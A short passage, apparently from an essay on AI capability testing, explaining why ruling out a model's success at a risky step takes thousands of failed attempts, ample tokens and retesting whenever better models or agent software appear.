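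To support that conclusion, a test has to give the model enough tokens that more time wouldn't help, and enough attempts to rule out occasional success. If a model fails 100 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who ran 1,000 independent copies and could check each result would almost certainly succeed at least once. Even at 0.3%, the chance would be about 95%. Testers who want to rule out success by 1,000 copies therefore need many thousands of failed attempts, or some other reason to think the step is beyond the model. They also have to repeat the test whenever a better model or better agent software comes out.
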